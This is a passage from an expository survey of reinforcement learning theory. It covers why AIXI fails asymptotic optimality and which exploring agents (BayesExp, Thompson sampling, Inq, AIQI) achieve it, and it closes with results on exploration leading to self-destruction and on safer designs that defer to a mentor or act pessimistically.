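1. Whenever AIXI is about to pull the right lever at step t, its true value is at most 1/t. Over the sequence of these steps, its true value therefore goes to zero.
2. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the difference between the value it expects and its true value goes to zero. At these steps, the value it expects must therefore go to zero as well.
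3. The value it expects cannot go to zero. Nothing in μ happens by chance, so μ gives probability 1 to everything AIXI observes. By Bayes' rule, the weight of μ can then never fall below its starting weight w(μ). Pulling the left lever forever would earn 1/2 in μ, so this policy has an expected value of at least w(μ)/2. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected value, so it must expect at least as much.

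The second and third steps contradict each other, so AIXI pulls the right lever only finitely often in μ. After some step t₀, it pulls only the left one.

The second half of the proof introduces another environment, ν. It is identical to μ before step t₀, and from then on the right lever gives a reward of 1 every time. A program for ν only has to contain a program for μ and the number t₀, so ν is computable. Up to step t₀, AIXI in ν sees what it would have seen in μ, so it does the same things. After t₀ it only pulls the left lever, which gives a reward of 1/2 in both environments, so its observations remain identical and it never finds out which environment it is in.

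From step t₀ on, the best possible value in ν is 1 and AIXI's value is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2 at every step and the average gap tends to 1/2. If t₀ were four million, the average gap would be at least 0.25 after eight million steps and at least 0.495 after 400 million. On the scale that Orseau and Armstrong use, where values for γ = 0.99 can reach 100, the gap is 50. AIXI therefore fails all three versions of the standard. It is not in a trap, since at any step it could start earning 1 by pulling the other lever.

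The second step of the argument relies on the convergence theorem, which was the most substantial result in AIXI's favour. AIXI stops exploring because it learns how little reward exploring brings, whereas a worse learner might continue because it kept overestimating that reward.

The proof does not show how large t₀ is. If w(μ) is one in a million, AIXI must always expect at least 0.0000005. The argument rules out further exploration once 1/t and the error in AIXI's forecast are each less than half of that. The first condition holds only after four million steps, and the convergence theorem gives no bound on when the second will hold. AIXI may stop exploring much earlier.

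### Is it a mistake to stop?

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, explains that the agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected reward does not justify more exploration. Orseau's second paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one".

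Both halves of that description are correct because they refer to different standards. In the example with the switching lever, the agent initially assigned a probability of only 1/402 to a switch after step 200, so by its own beliefs, continuing to check would have been wasteful. But asymptotic optimality requires an agent to do well in every environment of the class, however improbable the agent considers that environment.

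One can reasonably prefer the Bayesian standard, because an agent that has to guard against every computable surprise will spend effort on many that never happen. But this defence of AIXI needs a trustworthy prior, and we found no accepted way to choose one in the previous section. It also doesn't help with Orseau and Armstrong's question, because they define safe interruptibility by the asymptotic standard.

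Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. This is true if AIXI is certain about the results of what it is already doing. Its remaining doubt about other actions is too small to make testing them worthwhile, though in ν that doubt happens to be justified.

### The exact conditions

The theorem holds for every universal prior, because the only fact about the weights that the proof uses is that w(μ) is above zero, which is true of any universal prior by definition. A more natural universal machine or a heavier weight on ν would change t₀, but the proof could then choose a different environment as ν, one that changes after the new t₀. Lattimore and Hutter specify a "static" prior, meaning the agent fixes its weights before the first step and later changes them only by Bayes' rule.

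The discount function must be computable, since otherwise μ might not be. The horizon can be constant or grow, so lengthening it does not help here, even though that is the obvious remedy for an agent that explores too little.

The class of environments must contain at least all computable ones. Both μ and ν are deterministic, so the failure does not depend on noisy observations, and Lattimore and Hutter note that it already occurs if the class contains only deterministic environments. AIXI's beliefs also include the true environment from the beginning, with a weight that never falls, so this is not the familiar failure of a learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth.

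The theorem shows that, for each universal prior, AIXI keeps missing a better option in some computable environments. There are infinitely many of these, since the right lever may become the better option at any step after t₀. The theorem does not imply that AIXI does badly in most environments, or in any that people care about.

### A bad prior and any prior

Writers often cite Orseau's theorem together with Leike and Hutter's result about dogmatic priors. The two results support each other, but they are different claims.

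| | Leike and Hutter | Orseau |
|---|---|---|
| Which universal priors? | Some, which one builds for the purpose | All |
| What does AIXI do? | It follows a policy chosen in advance, however poor, as long as it expects more than ε from it | It explores for some time and then stops |
| Where does it fail? | In any environment where the chosen policy is poor but keeps AIXI's expectations above ε | In some environments that change after AIXI has stopped |
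| Would a better prior help? | Yes | No, it only changes which environments cause the failure |

Orseau's theorem shows that no universal prior, however sensible, makes AIXI asymptotically optimal, which Leike and Hutter's result alone does not establish. Their result adds that AIXI's failures aren't limited to contrived environments where a lever starts behaving differently after millions of steps, because under a bad prior AIXI can fail even at predicting a sequence of ones.

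### Where Bayes-optimal agents succeed

The theorem concerns agents that consider every computable environment possible. Bayes-optimal agents with narrower beliefs can be asymptotically optimal, even in the strong sense. The main tool for proving this is Hutter's self-optimising theorem.

Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent acts in μ and has reached history h at step t. Suppose also that there is a policy π(t) which, if it took over now, would have a small gap in every environment ν of the class, and that for each ν this gap goes to zero as t grows. Then the agent's own gap in μ goes to zero as well. The proof consists of two inequalities:

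w(μ | h) · (agent's gap in μ)
≤ sum over all ν of w(ν | h) · (agent's gap in ν)
≤ sum over all ν of w(ν | h) · (gap of π(t) in ν)

The first inequality holds because the sum includes the term for μ and no gap is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal agent has the highest value in the mixture, so no policy has a smaller weighted sum of gaps. By assumption, the last line goes to zero. Since the weight of the true environment μ does not, the agent's gap in μ must go to zero.

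The hard part is finding the policies π(t), which must do well in every environment of the class from a history they did not produce, even one that contains little information about the better options. Such policies exist for finite-state Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning the agent can always get back to any state, if the agent's horizon grows without limit. The policy π(t) ignores the history so far, explores the whole process, and then acts on what it has found.

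In any one such process, learning enough for a given level of accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, say 10,000. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t², the next 10,000 steps carry about 1 per cent of the remaining weight at step 1,000,000 and about 0.01 per cent at step 100,000,000. The loss from starting over becomes negligible, so the gap of π(t) goes to zero, and the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

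This argument fails in the class of all computable environments, because some of them can change at any time, so no fixed number of steps is enough to explore them. In Orseau's environment μ, a single exploratory pull also takes up nearly the whole horizon, no matter how long the horizon has become.

The growing horizon is also essential. With γ = 0.99, the 10,000 steps of exploration would take up practically all the remaining discount weight at every stage of the agent's life. A prior can then deter the agent from exploring, even if all its hypotheses are ergodic, by giving high probability to processes in which trying something new leads to a detour of, say, 1,000 steps without reward. The agent would get back eventually, but the steps after the detour carry only about 0.004 per cent of the discount weight, so a long detour is almost as bad for the agent as a permanent loss. Leike notes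 that, with a bounded horizon, Bayes-optimal agents are not asymptotically optimal in this class.

The exception applies to agents whose prior covers only ergodic processes. AIXI's prior also covers environments where a wrong move is punished forever, so the exception does not apply to AIXI even when its actual environment is ergodic. Leike shows that with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck in any loop of a Markov decision process, or on any lever in a set, as long as the expected reward there is above zero.

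Sequence prediction is an exception for a different reason. AIXI succeeds if it maximizes only the next reward and gets that reward by predicting the next bit correctly. Like any predictor, it gets the same evidence whatever it guesses, and a threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices because its horizon is one step.

The self-optimising theorem also applies when another policy produces the history. If that policy explores enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over afterwards will have learned what it needs. Leike considers exploring up to some step T and following AIXI from then on. With a large enough T, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value V*(μ, h) is arbitrarily small at the switch. But the agent cannot tell when T is large enough, because it would need to know μ to calculate that gap. Orseau's argument also applies again after the switch, because the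 weight of a deterministic true environment never falls during the exploration phase either. AIXI stops exploring at some later step, and there is a computable environment that changes after that.

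## Which agents achieve asymptotic optimality, and how do they explore?

AIXI explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward, and in some computable environments it stops too early. The obvious fix is an agent that never stops exploring. But exploring sacrifices reward, so this agent would have to explore often enough to notice every relevant change and rarely enough that the lost reward becomes negligible over time. Whether it can do both depends on how far ahead it looks and whether it may act at random.

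### What no deterministic agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter proved three limits for the class of all deterministic computable environments:

- If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- Under some discount functions, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

In these results, a policy is a rule that picks one definite action after each history. Leike emphasises that the limits on strong optimality and on far-sighted agents hold only for such deterministic policies, but most of the agents described below act at random at least some of the time.

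To prove the limit on strong asymptotic optimality, Lattimore and Hutter use two actions, up and down. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the discount weight. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. If a policy plays down 29 times in a row, its value at the start of that run is at most 0.374, compared with an optimal value of 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some step T.

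Environment ν is the same as μ until step T. After that, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, unless the agent plays down 29 times in a row. The 29th down and every later one then give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run after T, so it receives the same percepts in ν as in μ and behaves the same way. Its value in ν is at most 0.5. Switching permanently to down at any time after T would have a value of at least 0.755, because only the first 28 steps would go unrewarded. The gap therefore stays above 1/4 forever.

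With a constant horizon, a simpler environment would be enough, since even one wasted step loses 0.005. The long runs make the argument also work for growing horizons, where the loss from a single wasted step keeps shrinking. The argument needs T to be a fixed number because a program for ν has to contain it. A policy that acts at random may make its last long run at a different step each time, or may keep making long runs forever.

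The limit on computable policies has a short proof. For any computable policy π, there is an environment that runs π itself and gives reward 1 whenever the agent does anything else. π gets no reward there, so its gap is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter are not too worried by this, because the environment is built to defeat one policy and is about as complex as that policy, and the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. They see a possible problem if the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two could then drive each other to ever greater complexity.

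They left open whether a program with access to random numbers could do better, but thought it unlikely. For the strong standard, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) states that a simple modification of the proof also covers random policies. For instance, the environment could give a reward of 1 for whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take. The policy then averages at most about 1/2 per step when 1 is available. This gap never closes, so the policy would also fail the weak standard, provided a program can compute the policy's probabilities.

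The remaining limit concerns agents that look very far ahead. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), about half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. Suppose up gives a reward of 1/2, down gives 1/4, and the agent can find out whether down leads to something better only by playing it from some step t until step 2t. By the time it ends, each such exploration has taken up half of the agent's life and raised the average gap to at least 1/64. An agent that keeps exploring in this way fails the weak standard, and an agent that stops fails it in an environment where down would have started to give 1. Leike cites a later result by Lattimore that extends this limit to every discount function whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

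A growing horizon helps Bayes-optimal agents in ergodic Markov decision processes, but it becomes an obstacle if it grows too fast, because an agent may have to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time. Leike illustrates this with a corridor one horizon long that leads to a large reward, but only after a door has opened at some unknown step. The agent has to walk the whole corridor to find out whether the door is open. Since a closed door could still open later, the agent has to come back infinitely often.

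### Exploring in phases

Lattimore and Hutter also constructed an agent that passes the weak test under geometric discounting. It works from a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments and does the following:

1. Find the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history so far, and take the action that is best in it.
2. At each step t, start a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. A burst lasts about log t steps, and during it the agent picks its actions by tossing a fair coin.

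In the first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts on average and spends only about a hundred steps exploring. The share of time it spends exploring goes to zero, but it keeps starting new bursts forever because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

The agent's model can change only finitely often. The agent only moves down the list, since an environment that has made a wrong prediction stays ruled out, and it never moves past the true environment, which makes no wrong predictions. So it settles on some environment ν. Suppose acting on ν were clearly worse than acting optimally for a lasting share of the agent's life. At each moment when this is so, the optimal actions would soon produce a percept that ν does not predict, since otherwise acting on ν would be equally good. Infinitely many bursts start at such moments, and in each one the coin tosses have some fixed chance of matching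 the optimal actions for long enough to expose the error. With probability 1 this eventually happens and rules out ν, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it.

The fixed chance can be extremely small. To expose an error that causes a loss of 0.01 when γ = 0.99, the proof relies on about 459 coin tosses in a row matching the best policy. The probability of this is below one in 10^138, and the bursts are not that long until about step 10^199. The agent would discover many errors far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

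The agent is not computable either, because no program can list all computable environments. It becomes computable, given a random number generator, for smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. Orseau and Armstrong later adapted this agent so that people could safely interrupt it.

Lattimore and Hutter expected that adding the same kind of exploration to AIXI would make AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore's doctoral thesis of 2013 took up the idea of an exploring Bayesian agent but replaced the coin tosses with planned exploration. The resulting agent, BayesExp, measures how much it could learn by information gain, the expected drop in the entropy of its weights over environments. As Leike describes it, BayesExp repeats these steps:

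1. Work out the largest information gain that any policy could be expected to bring within the next effective horizon.
2. If this exceeds a threshold ε(t), follow that policy for the whole horizon.
3. If not, take one step as AIXI would.

The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually explores even when it expects to learn only a little. In the two environments from earlier, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.6 in both, while the right lever gives one with probability 0.4 in A and 0.9 in B. If the agent assigns weight 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B, pulling the left lever provides no information, and pulling the right lever provides about 0.18 bits on average. BayesExp therefore pulls the right lever once its threshold is low enough, however much reward it expects to lose by doing so.

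This also lets the agent escape a dogmatic prior. If the punishing environment has a weight of about 0.99 and a departure would reveal whether it is the true one, the expected information gain from departing is about 0.08 bits. That gain does not shrink while the agent conforms, but the exploration threshold does. The threshold eventually falls below the gain, and BayesExp departs.

Seeking information gain avoids a problem with agents that Orseau had studied earlier, which seek out percepts they cannot predict and so get distracted by noise. If a lever gives reward at random with a known probability, its outcome will always be unpredictable, but the agent learns nothing by pulling it.

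BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including those with chance events, if its horizon never shrinks and H(t)/ε(t) grows more slowly than t. Here H(t) is the length of an exploration phase, and ε(t) is the threshold for the information the agent must expect to gain from one. Roughly, this condition limits the share of time spent exploring. If the entropy of the prior is finite, the agent can expect to gain only a limited amount of information over its lifetime. Each phase provides at least ε(t) of it, so the number of phases is at most proportional to 1/ε(t), and their total length is at most proportional to H(t)/ε(t). For γ = 0.99 and ε(t) = 1/√t, H(t)/ε(t) is about 69 per cent of t at step 1,000,000 but 0.14 per cent at step 10^12. A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

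Leike's thesis also describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that, unlike AIXI, is limit computable. In this respect, an agent that explores enough can be easier to approximate than AIXI.

### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

An agent can also explore without separate exploration phases. William Thompson proposed a method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to arbitrary countable classes of environments. Their agent draws one environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight, and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon before drawing again.

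AIXI averages over all environments before it acts, so a better option that it considers unlikely may never affect its behaviour. In 1 per cent of its draws, a Thompson sampler acts as if an environment with a weight of 1 per cent were the true one. In the earlier example of a lever that may switch permanently from a reward of 0 to a reward of 1, the Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 checked the lever at step 200, found no switch, and never checked again. If a Thompson sampler made the same check, its probability that the lever has switched since then would rise towards 1/202, and each draw would pick an environment with such a switch with that probability. If every draw lasts 459 steps, the next check comes after roughly 93,000 steps on average. The sampler never stops checking, though later checks are much rarer still.

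Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which requires the expected gap at step t to go to zero. The agent can draw three kinds of environment. In the first kind, the best policy is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing one does no harm. The second kind predicts more reward than the true environment can deliver. When the agent follows the best policy for one of these, it gets less reward than predicted and lowers that environment's weight. The third kind predicts too little reward, and following the best policy for one of these may never reveal the error. But when the agent draws an environment of the first kind, it earns more than the third kind predicted, so the third kind loses weight too. Leike notes that this argument is easy to make rigorous if nothing happens by chance. Otherwise, a low reward may just be bad luck, so the actual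 proof uses a different argument.

The theorem needs no condition on the discount function, so it covers even the far-sighted agents for which no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues showed, with an example developed jointly with Armstrong, that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. They did not settle whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

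In the example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action starts a detour and gives no reward. One step into the detour, the agent can turn back, which takes one more step without reward, or go on, which takes at least two. In the true environment, going on never leads to a better reward. But for every k, the class also contains an environment in which it does after step k. The agent can never rule out all of these environments, so it keeps drawing them and taking the detour, each time committing to both steps in advance. If γ is 0.9, turning back after the first step has a value of 0.45, and going on has a value of at most 0.405. With probability 1, the agent infinitely often goes on when turning back is better by at least 0.045.

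Thompson sampling can do poorly by the Bayesian standard. Leike and colleagues consider one lever that gives a reward of almost 1 and n others. One of the others, unknown to the agent, gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the nearly perfect lever, but Thompson sampling tries half of the others on average before it finds the best one. For n = 100 and a first lever that gives 0.995, their formulas give a loss over 100 steps of 0.5 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 50 for Thompson sampling.

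The prior still strongly affects how long Thompson sampling takes to become optimal. Hutter's class of environments contains the mixture ξ itself, and one can give ξ a prior weight of, say, 0.999999. Thompson sampling then nearly always draws ξ and acts as AIXI would. It still becomes optimal in mean, but this may take a very long time.

Leike and colleagues also connect asymptotic optimality with regret, which is how much less total undiscounted reward the agent collects than the best policy for the environment would have collected from the start. Regret includes reward lost to early mistakes, which asymptotic optimality ignores. They assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that if an agent acts as badly as possible until step t and optimally after that, the value it loses from step t on goes to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, any agent that is asymptotically optimal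 in mean has an average regret per step that goes to zero, provided the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than time. The assumption is very demanding under geometric discounting, because the time available for recovery never grows. It is easier to meet if the reward at step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, because the horizon that covers 99 per cent of the remaining weight then grows from about 940 steps at step 10,000 to about 9,200 at step 1,000,000.

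Thompson sampling picks its hypothesis at random, but an agent can also pick optimistically. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent with a finite set of deterministic environments. It picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those consistent with its history. It follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts that environment, then picks again in the same way.

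After finitely many contradictions, the agent keeps one hypothesis for good. Nothing contradicts this hypothesis, so the agent receives exactly the rewards it predicts. The true environment was also on the list, so the chosen hypothesis predicts at least as much reward as the best policy could earn in the true environment. The agent therefore acts optimally from then on, even if its hypothesis is wrong about what would happen if it behaved differently.

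This agent also makes a bounded number of mistakes. A wrong hypothesis can cause a serious loss only during the last effective horizon before a percept contradicts it, so the total number of steps with a serious loss is at most about one horizon per environment. With 100 environments and γ = 0.99, the agent's value is more than 0.01 below the optimum on at most about 46,000 steps, whatever the order of the list. None of the guarantees described here for infinite classes gives a concrete number like this.

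When environments involve chance, an unlikely percept doesn't rule one out. Sunehag and Hutter's agent then discards an environment once the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability assigned by any environment. With 100 environments and z = 0.00001, there is a probability of at least 0.999 that the agent's gap from optimal value eventually falls below any positive margin and stays there. In the remaining cases, the agent may have discarded the true environment.

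Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to compact classes, but their proof for a finite list of environments does not carry over to all computable environments. Each time the optimistic agent fails to get the reward it expected, there may be another computable environment in which the next attempt brings maximum reward forever, so the agent may never run out of such environments to test.

### Reaching the strong standard

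In 2016, nobody knew whether a random policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and colleagues expected that Thompson sampling could achieve this by drawing a new environment at every step, under strong assumptions about the discount function.

The up/down environments show why randomness helps. Suppose an agent chooses independently at each step t, playing down with probability t^(−1/29) and up otherwise, and plays down forever once down pays 1. The probability of playing down goes to zero, so in μ, where down never pays, the agent's gap also goes to zero. But the chance of 29 downs in a row is roughly 1/t, and the sum of these chances over all steps is infinite. So for any T, the agent will with probability 1 make such a run after step T and collect the higher reward in ν. Because it never commits to a run in advance, its value never drops by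 a fixed amount, as Thompson sampling's does. The gap in μ closes very slowly, though, because the probability of playing down falls to 0.1 only at step 10^29.

In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), a Bayesian agent that explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with chance events, as long as its horizon is bounded. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* explains that if the horizon grew, the stretch of future that matters to the agent might grow faster than the agent could learn about it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class of environments. Inq is computable for finite classes but not for the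 full class, and any Bayesian agent can use its way of exploring.

All the agents so far learn about environments and then plan. Most practical reinforcement learning uses no explicit model and learns directly how much reward each action tends to bring. Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI* and describe it as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. AIQI applies Bayes' rule to predictors of its own future reward. Before each step, it estimates the discounted reward over the next H steps for every available action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a fixed probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random.

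The agent learns the reward over H steps only after those steps have passed, so it cannot use the outcome of its last action to predict the outcome of the next one. AIQI therefore alternates between N predictors, where N is at least H. Each makes a prediction only every N steps, by which time the outcome of its previous prediction is known.

AIQI does not plan, but it can still learn to carry out long plans. Suppose it happens to play down 28 times in a row in the up/down environment ν. Once its predictions are accurate, it recognizes that another down is best. After 27 downs, it can then expect to complete the run, so down becomes the best action there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. Constant random exploration gives every such sequence a positive probability, so the agent can keep testing its predictions about each one.

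AIQI's guarantee is strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which means that with probability 1 the gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. Suitable settings, chosen in advance, can make ε arbitrarily small. With fixed settings the gap need not go to zero, because AIQI ignores rewards beyond H steps, rounds its estimates and never reduces its random exploration. In an environment where one wrong action can eliminate all later reward, exploring with probability τ at each step can by itself lower AIQI's value by up to about τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, keeping this loss below 0.01 requires τ to be about 0.0001, or one random action in 10,000 steps. AIXI cannot meet even this guarantee for any ε below 1/4, because the up/down argument rules it out for every deterministic policy.

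Kim and Lee's main assumption is a "grain of truth", which means that each predictor must give some weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's future rewards. These rewards depend on what AIQI will do, which in turn depends on its predictors, so the class of hypotheses has to be rich enough to describe an agent that uses that same class. Kim and Lee point to reflective oracles as a solution. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The assumption then holds if the oracle can also be used to estimate the environment's probabilities. This assumption is stronger than AIXI's, which only requires the true environment to be among its candidates.

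By the self-optimising theorem, AIXI can learn to act well from a history that another, more exploratory policy produced. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI does not always have this advantage. Lattimore and Hutter say the same of their own exploring agent, which has to be free to choose its own actions.

### The agents compared

The table uses "countable class" for any countable set of environments that contains the true one, with or without chance events.

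| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Environments and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts of about log t steps, started with probability 1/t | Weak | All deterministic computable environments; geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a whole horizon if the expected gain exceeds a falling threshold | Weak | Any countable class; horizon grows more slowly than time |
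| Thompson sampling | Follows the best policy for one randomly drawn environment for a whole horizon | In mean, but not strong | Any countable class; any discount function with a finite sum |
| Optimistic agent, no chance events | Follows the most promising environment until a percept contradicts it | Exactly optimal after finitely many steps | Finite classes; geometric discounting |
| Optimistic agent, with chance events | Follows the most promising environment that is still plausible | Gap goes to zero with a probability close to 1 | Finite classes; geometric discounting |
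| Inq | Explores at random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong | All computable environments; bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Takes a random action with fixed probability τ | Gap eventually at most about ε | Environments that meet the grain of truth condition; geometric discounting |

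## Is the exploration that these guarantees require safe?

To become optimal in every computable environment, an agent has to keep trying actions whose results it doesn't know. Some of these actions may lead into a trap, and an agent that falls into one can still count as asymptotically optimal.

### How a trapped agent passes the test

Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has never pulled the right one. The first pull of the right lever makes every reward from then on 1 in the prize environment and 0 in the trap environment. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it pulls that lever.

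| | Prize environment | Trap environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never pulls right | Earns 0.5 per step, gap stays at 0.5 | Earns 0.5 per step, gap is 0 |
| Agent pulls right at some point | Earns 1 per step afterwards, gap is 0 | Earns nothing afterwards, gap is 0 |

In the trap environment, an agent that earns 0.5 forever and one that earns nothing both meet the standard. In the prize environment, only the agent that pulls the right lever does. An agent that has to meet the standard in both environments must therefore pull that lever eventually, even if the prize has a probability of one in a million.

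*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) criticises asymptotic optimality on the grounds that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. But an agent that learns only by trying things must either risk irreversible harm or leave some actions untested, whatever standard it is held to.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

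In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, every strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

"Destroyed" is deliberately left undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. The proof holds under either definition because it works for any event.

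"Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if two conditions hold:

- Some type of situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring forever.
- Some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps k from any such situation, causes the event with a probability above some fixed ε > 0.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it is unable to destroy itself. They concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program. But a person or an autopilot in the real world can do so many things that some of them are bound to be fatal, and losing access to all the fatal ones would mean losing most of one's abilities. Even a pen gives a person the means to destroy himself, a danger that staff at mental hospitals recognise. The theorem is therefore alarming for agents in the open world, but an agent in a well-protected environment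 could satisfy it without coming to harm.

The assumption is that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. It is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if the agent gets a reward of 1 on 99 of every 100 steps and 0 on the other. With γ = 0.99, the agent's value then never exceeds about 0.994.

The main step of the proof is a lemma that the agent tries every computable policy. For any such policy π, any number of steps m and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will follow π for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

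Suppose first that m is 1 and that the agent takes π's action in this situation only five times. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes that action a sixth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, and the agent never discovers the difference. Every time the situation recurs, the agent could get a value of 1 by taking π's action, but its actual value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The gap therefore doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument extends to longer runs one step at a time. If the agent completes runs of m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing a run of m, and the sixth such run could lead to a reward of 1 forever.

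The theorem holds because, if destruction stays accessible, the agent follows the destructive policy for k steps infinitely often, and each time its chance of surviving is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 separate attempts is at most about 0.00005, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker. Either the agent is destroyed, or the share of its steps in which destruction is accessible falls to zero, so the agent might survive if dangerous opportunities became ever rarer. However, Cohen and colleagues note that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in environments that contain a heaven. The theorem doesn't formally cover AIQI's weaker guarantee, but AIQI's constant random exploration has the same effect.

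The theorem does not specify when any of this happens. An agent could run safely for longer than its designers care about, especially if the fatal sequence of actions is long. But the designers couldn't infer that from the optimality guarantee, which concerns only the long run.

### Is AIXI right to stop exploring?

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question that an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to settle. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

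One might object that the theorem depends on far-fetched environments, such as one in which the sixth attempt at something opens the gates of heaven. People don't worry that the laws of physics will change tomorrow, and much of their exploration is harmless. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether he will like it but is confident that it won't kill him. This objection is a good reason to stop requiring success in every computable environment. It also supports the Bayesian approach, since the diner uses prior knowledge to tell harmless experiments from dangerous ones.

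Bayes optimality alone puts almost no constraint on how much an agent explores, which is a problem with adopting it in place of the asymptotic standard. In the example with the prize and the trap, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the right lever if it gives the prize a probability above one half. An agent that gives the prize a probability of 0.4 leaves the lever alone and may forgo half its possible reward forever. An agent that gives it 0.51 pulls the lever immediately and accepts what it estimates to be a 49 per cent chance of permanent ruin. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, and neither can learn anything that would correct its prior before it has to decide.

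Whether AIXI explores safely therefore depends entirely on its prior. Its caution is sensible if the prior correctly identifies which actions are dangerous, but under a dogmatic prior AIXI avoids harmless actions just as firmly. Bayes optimality allows an agent to refuse a bad gamble, which asymptotic optimality does not, but it cannot ensure that the agent recognises one.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Parenting would also help a Bayes-optimal agent, because it reduces the conflict between learning and staying safe.

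### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an existing system that its designers trust. Mentee normally acts as AIXI would, but at any step it may let the mentor choose the action. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. As with BayesExp, the amount it can expect to learn is limited, so the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. If the agent's horizon is bounded, its value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's.

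In one experiment, approximations of Mentee, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq moved around a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both its mentor and the other agents. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose on about 7 per cent of the steps. However, a mentor with perfect knowledge of the traps is a generous assumption, and the agents planned only six steps ahead.

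The theorem doesn't apply to Mentee because Mentee gives up asymptotic optimality. If the mentor never tries some valuable option, Mentee may never find out about it. Mentee's safety is also limited to exploration. When it acts on its own judgement, it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, and a wrong generalisation could still lead to its destruction.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this second danger. Their agent has a pessimism setting β between 0 and 1 and does the following at each step:

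1. Take the environments with the highest current weights until their total weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of these environments, and pick the policy for which this worst case is best.
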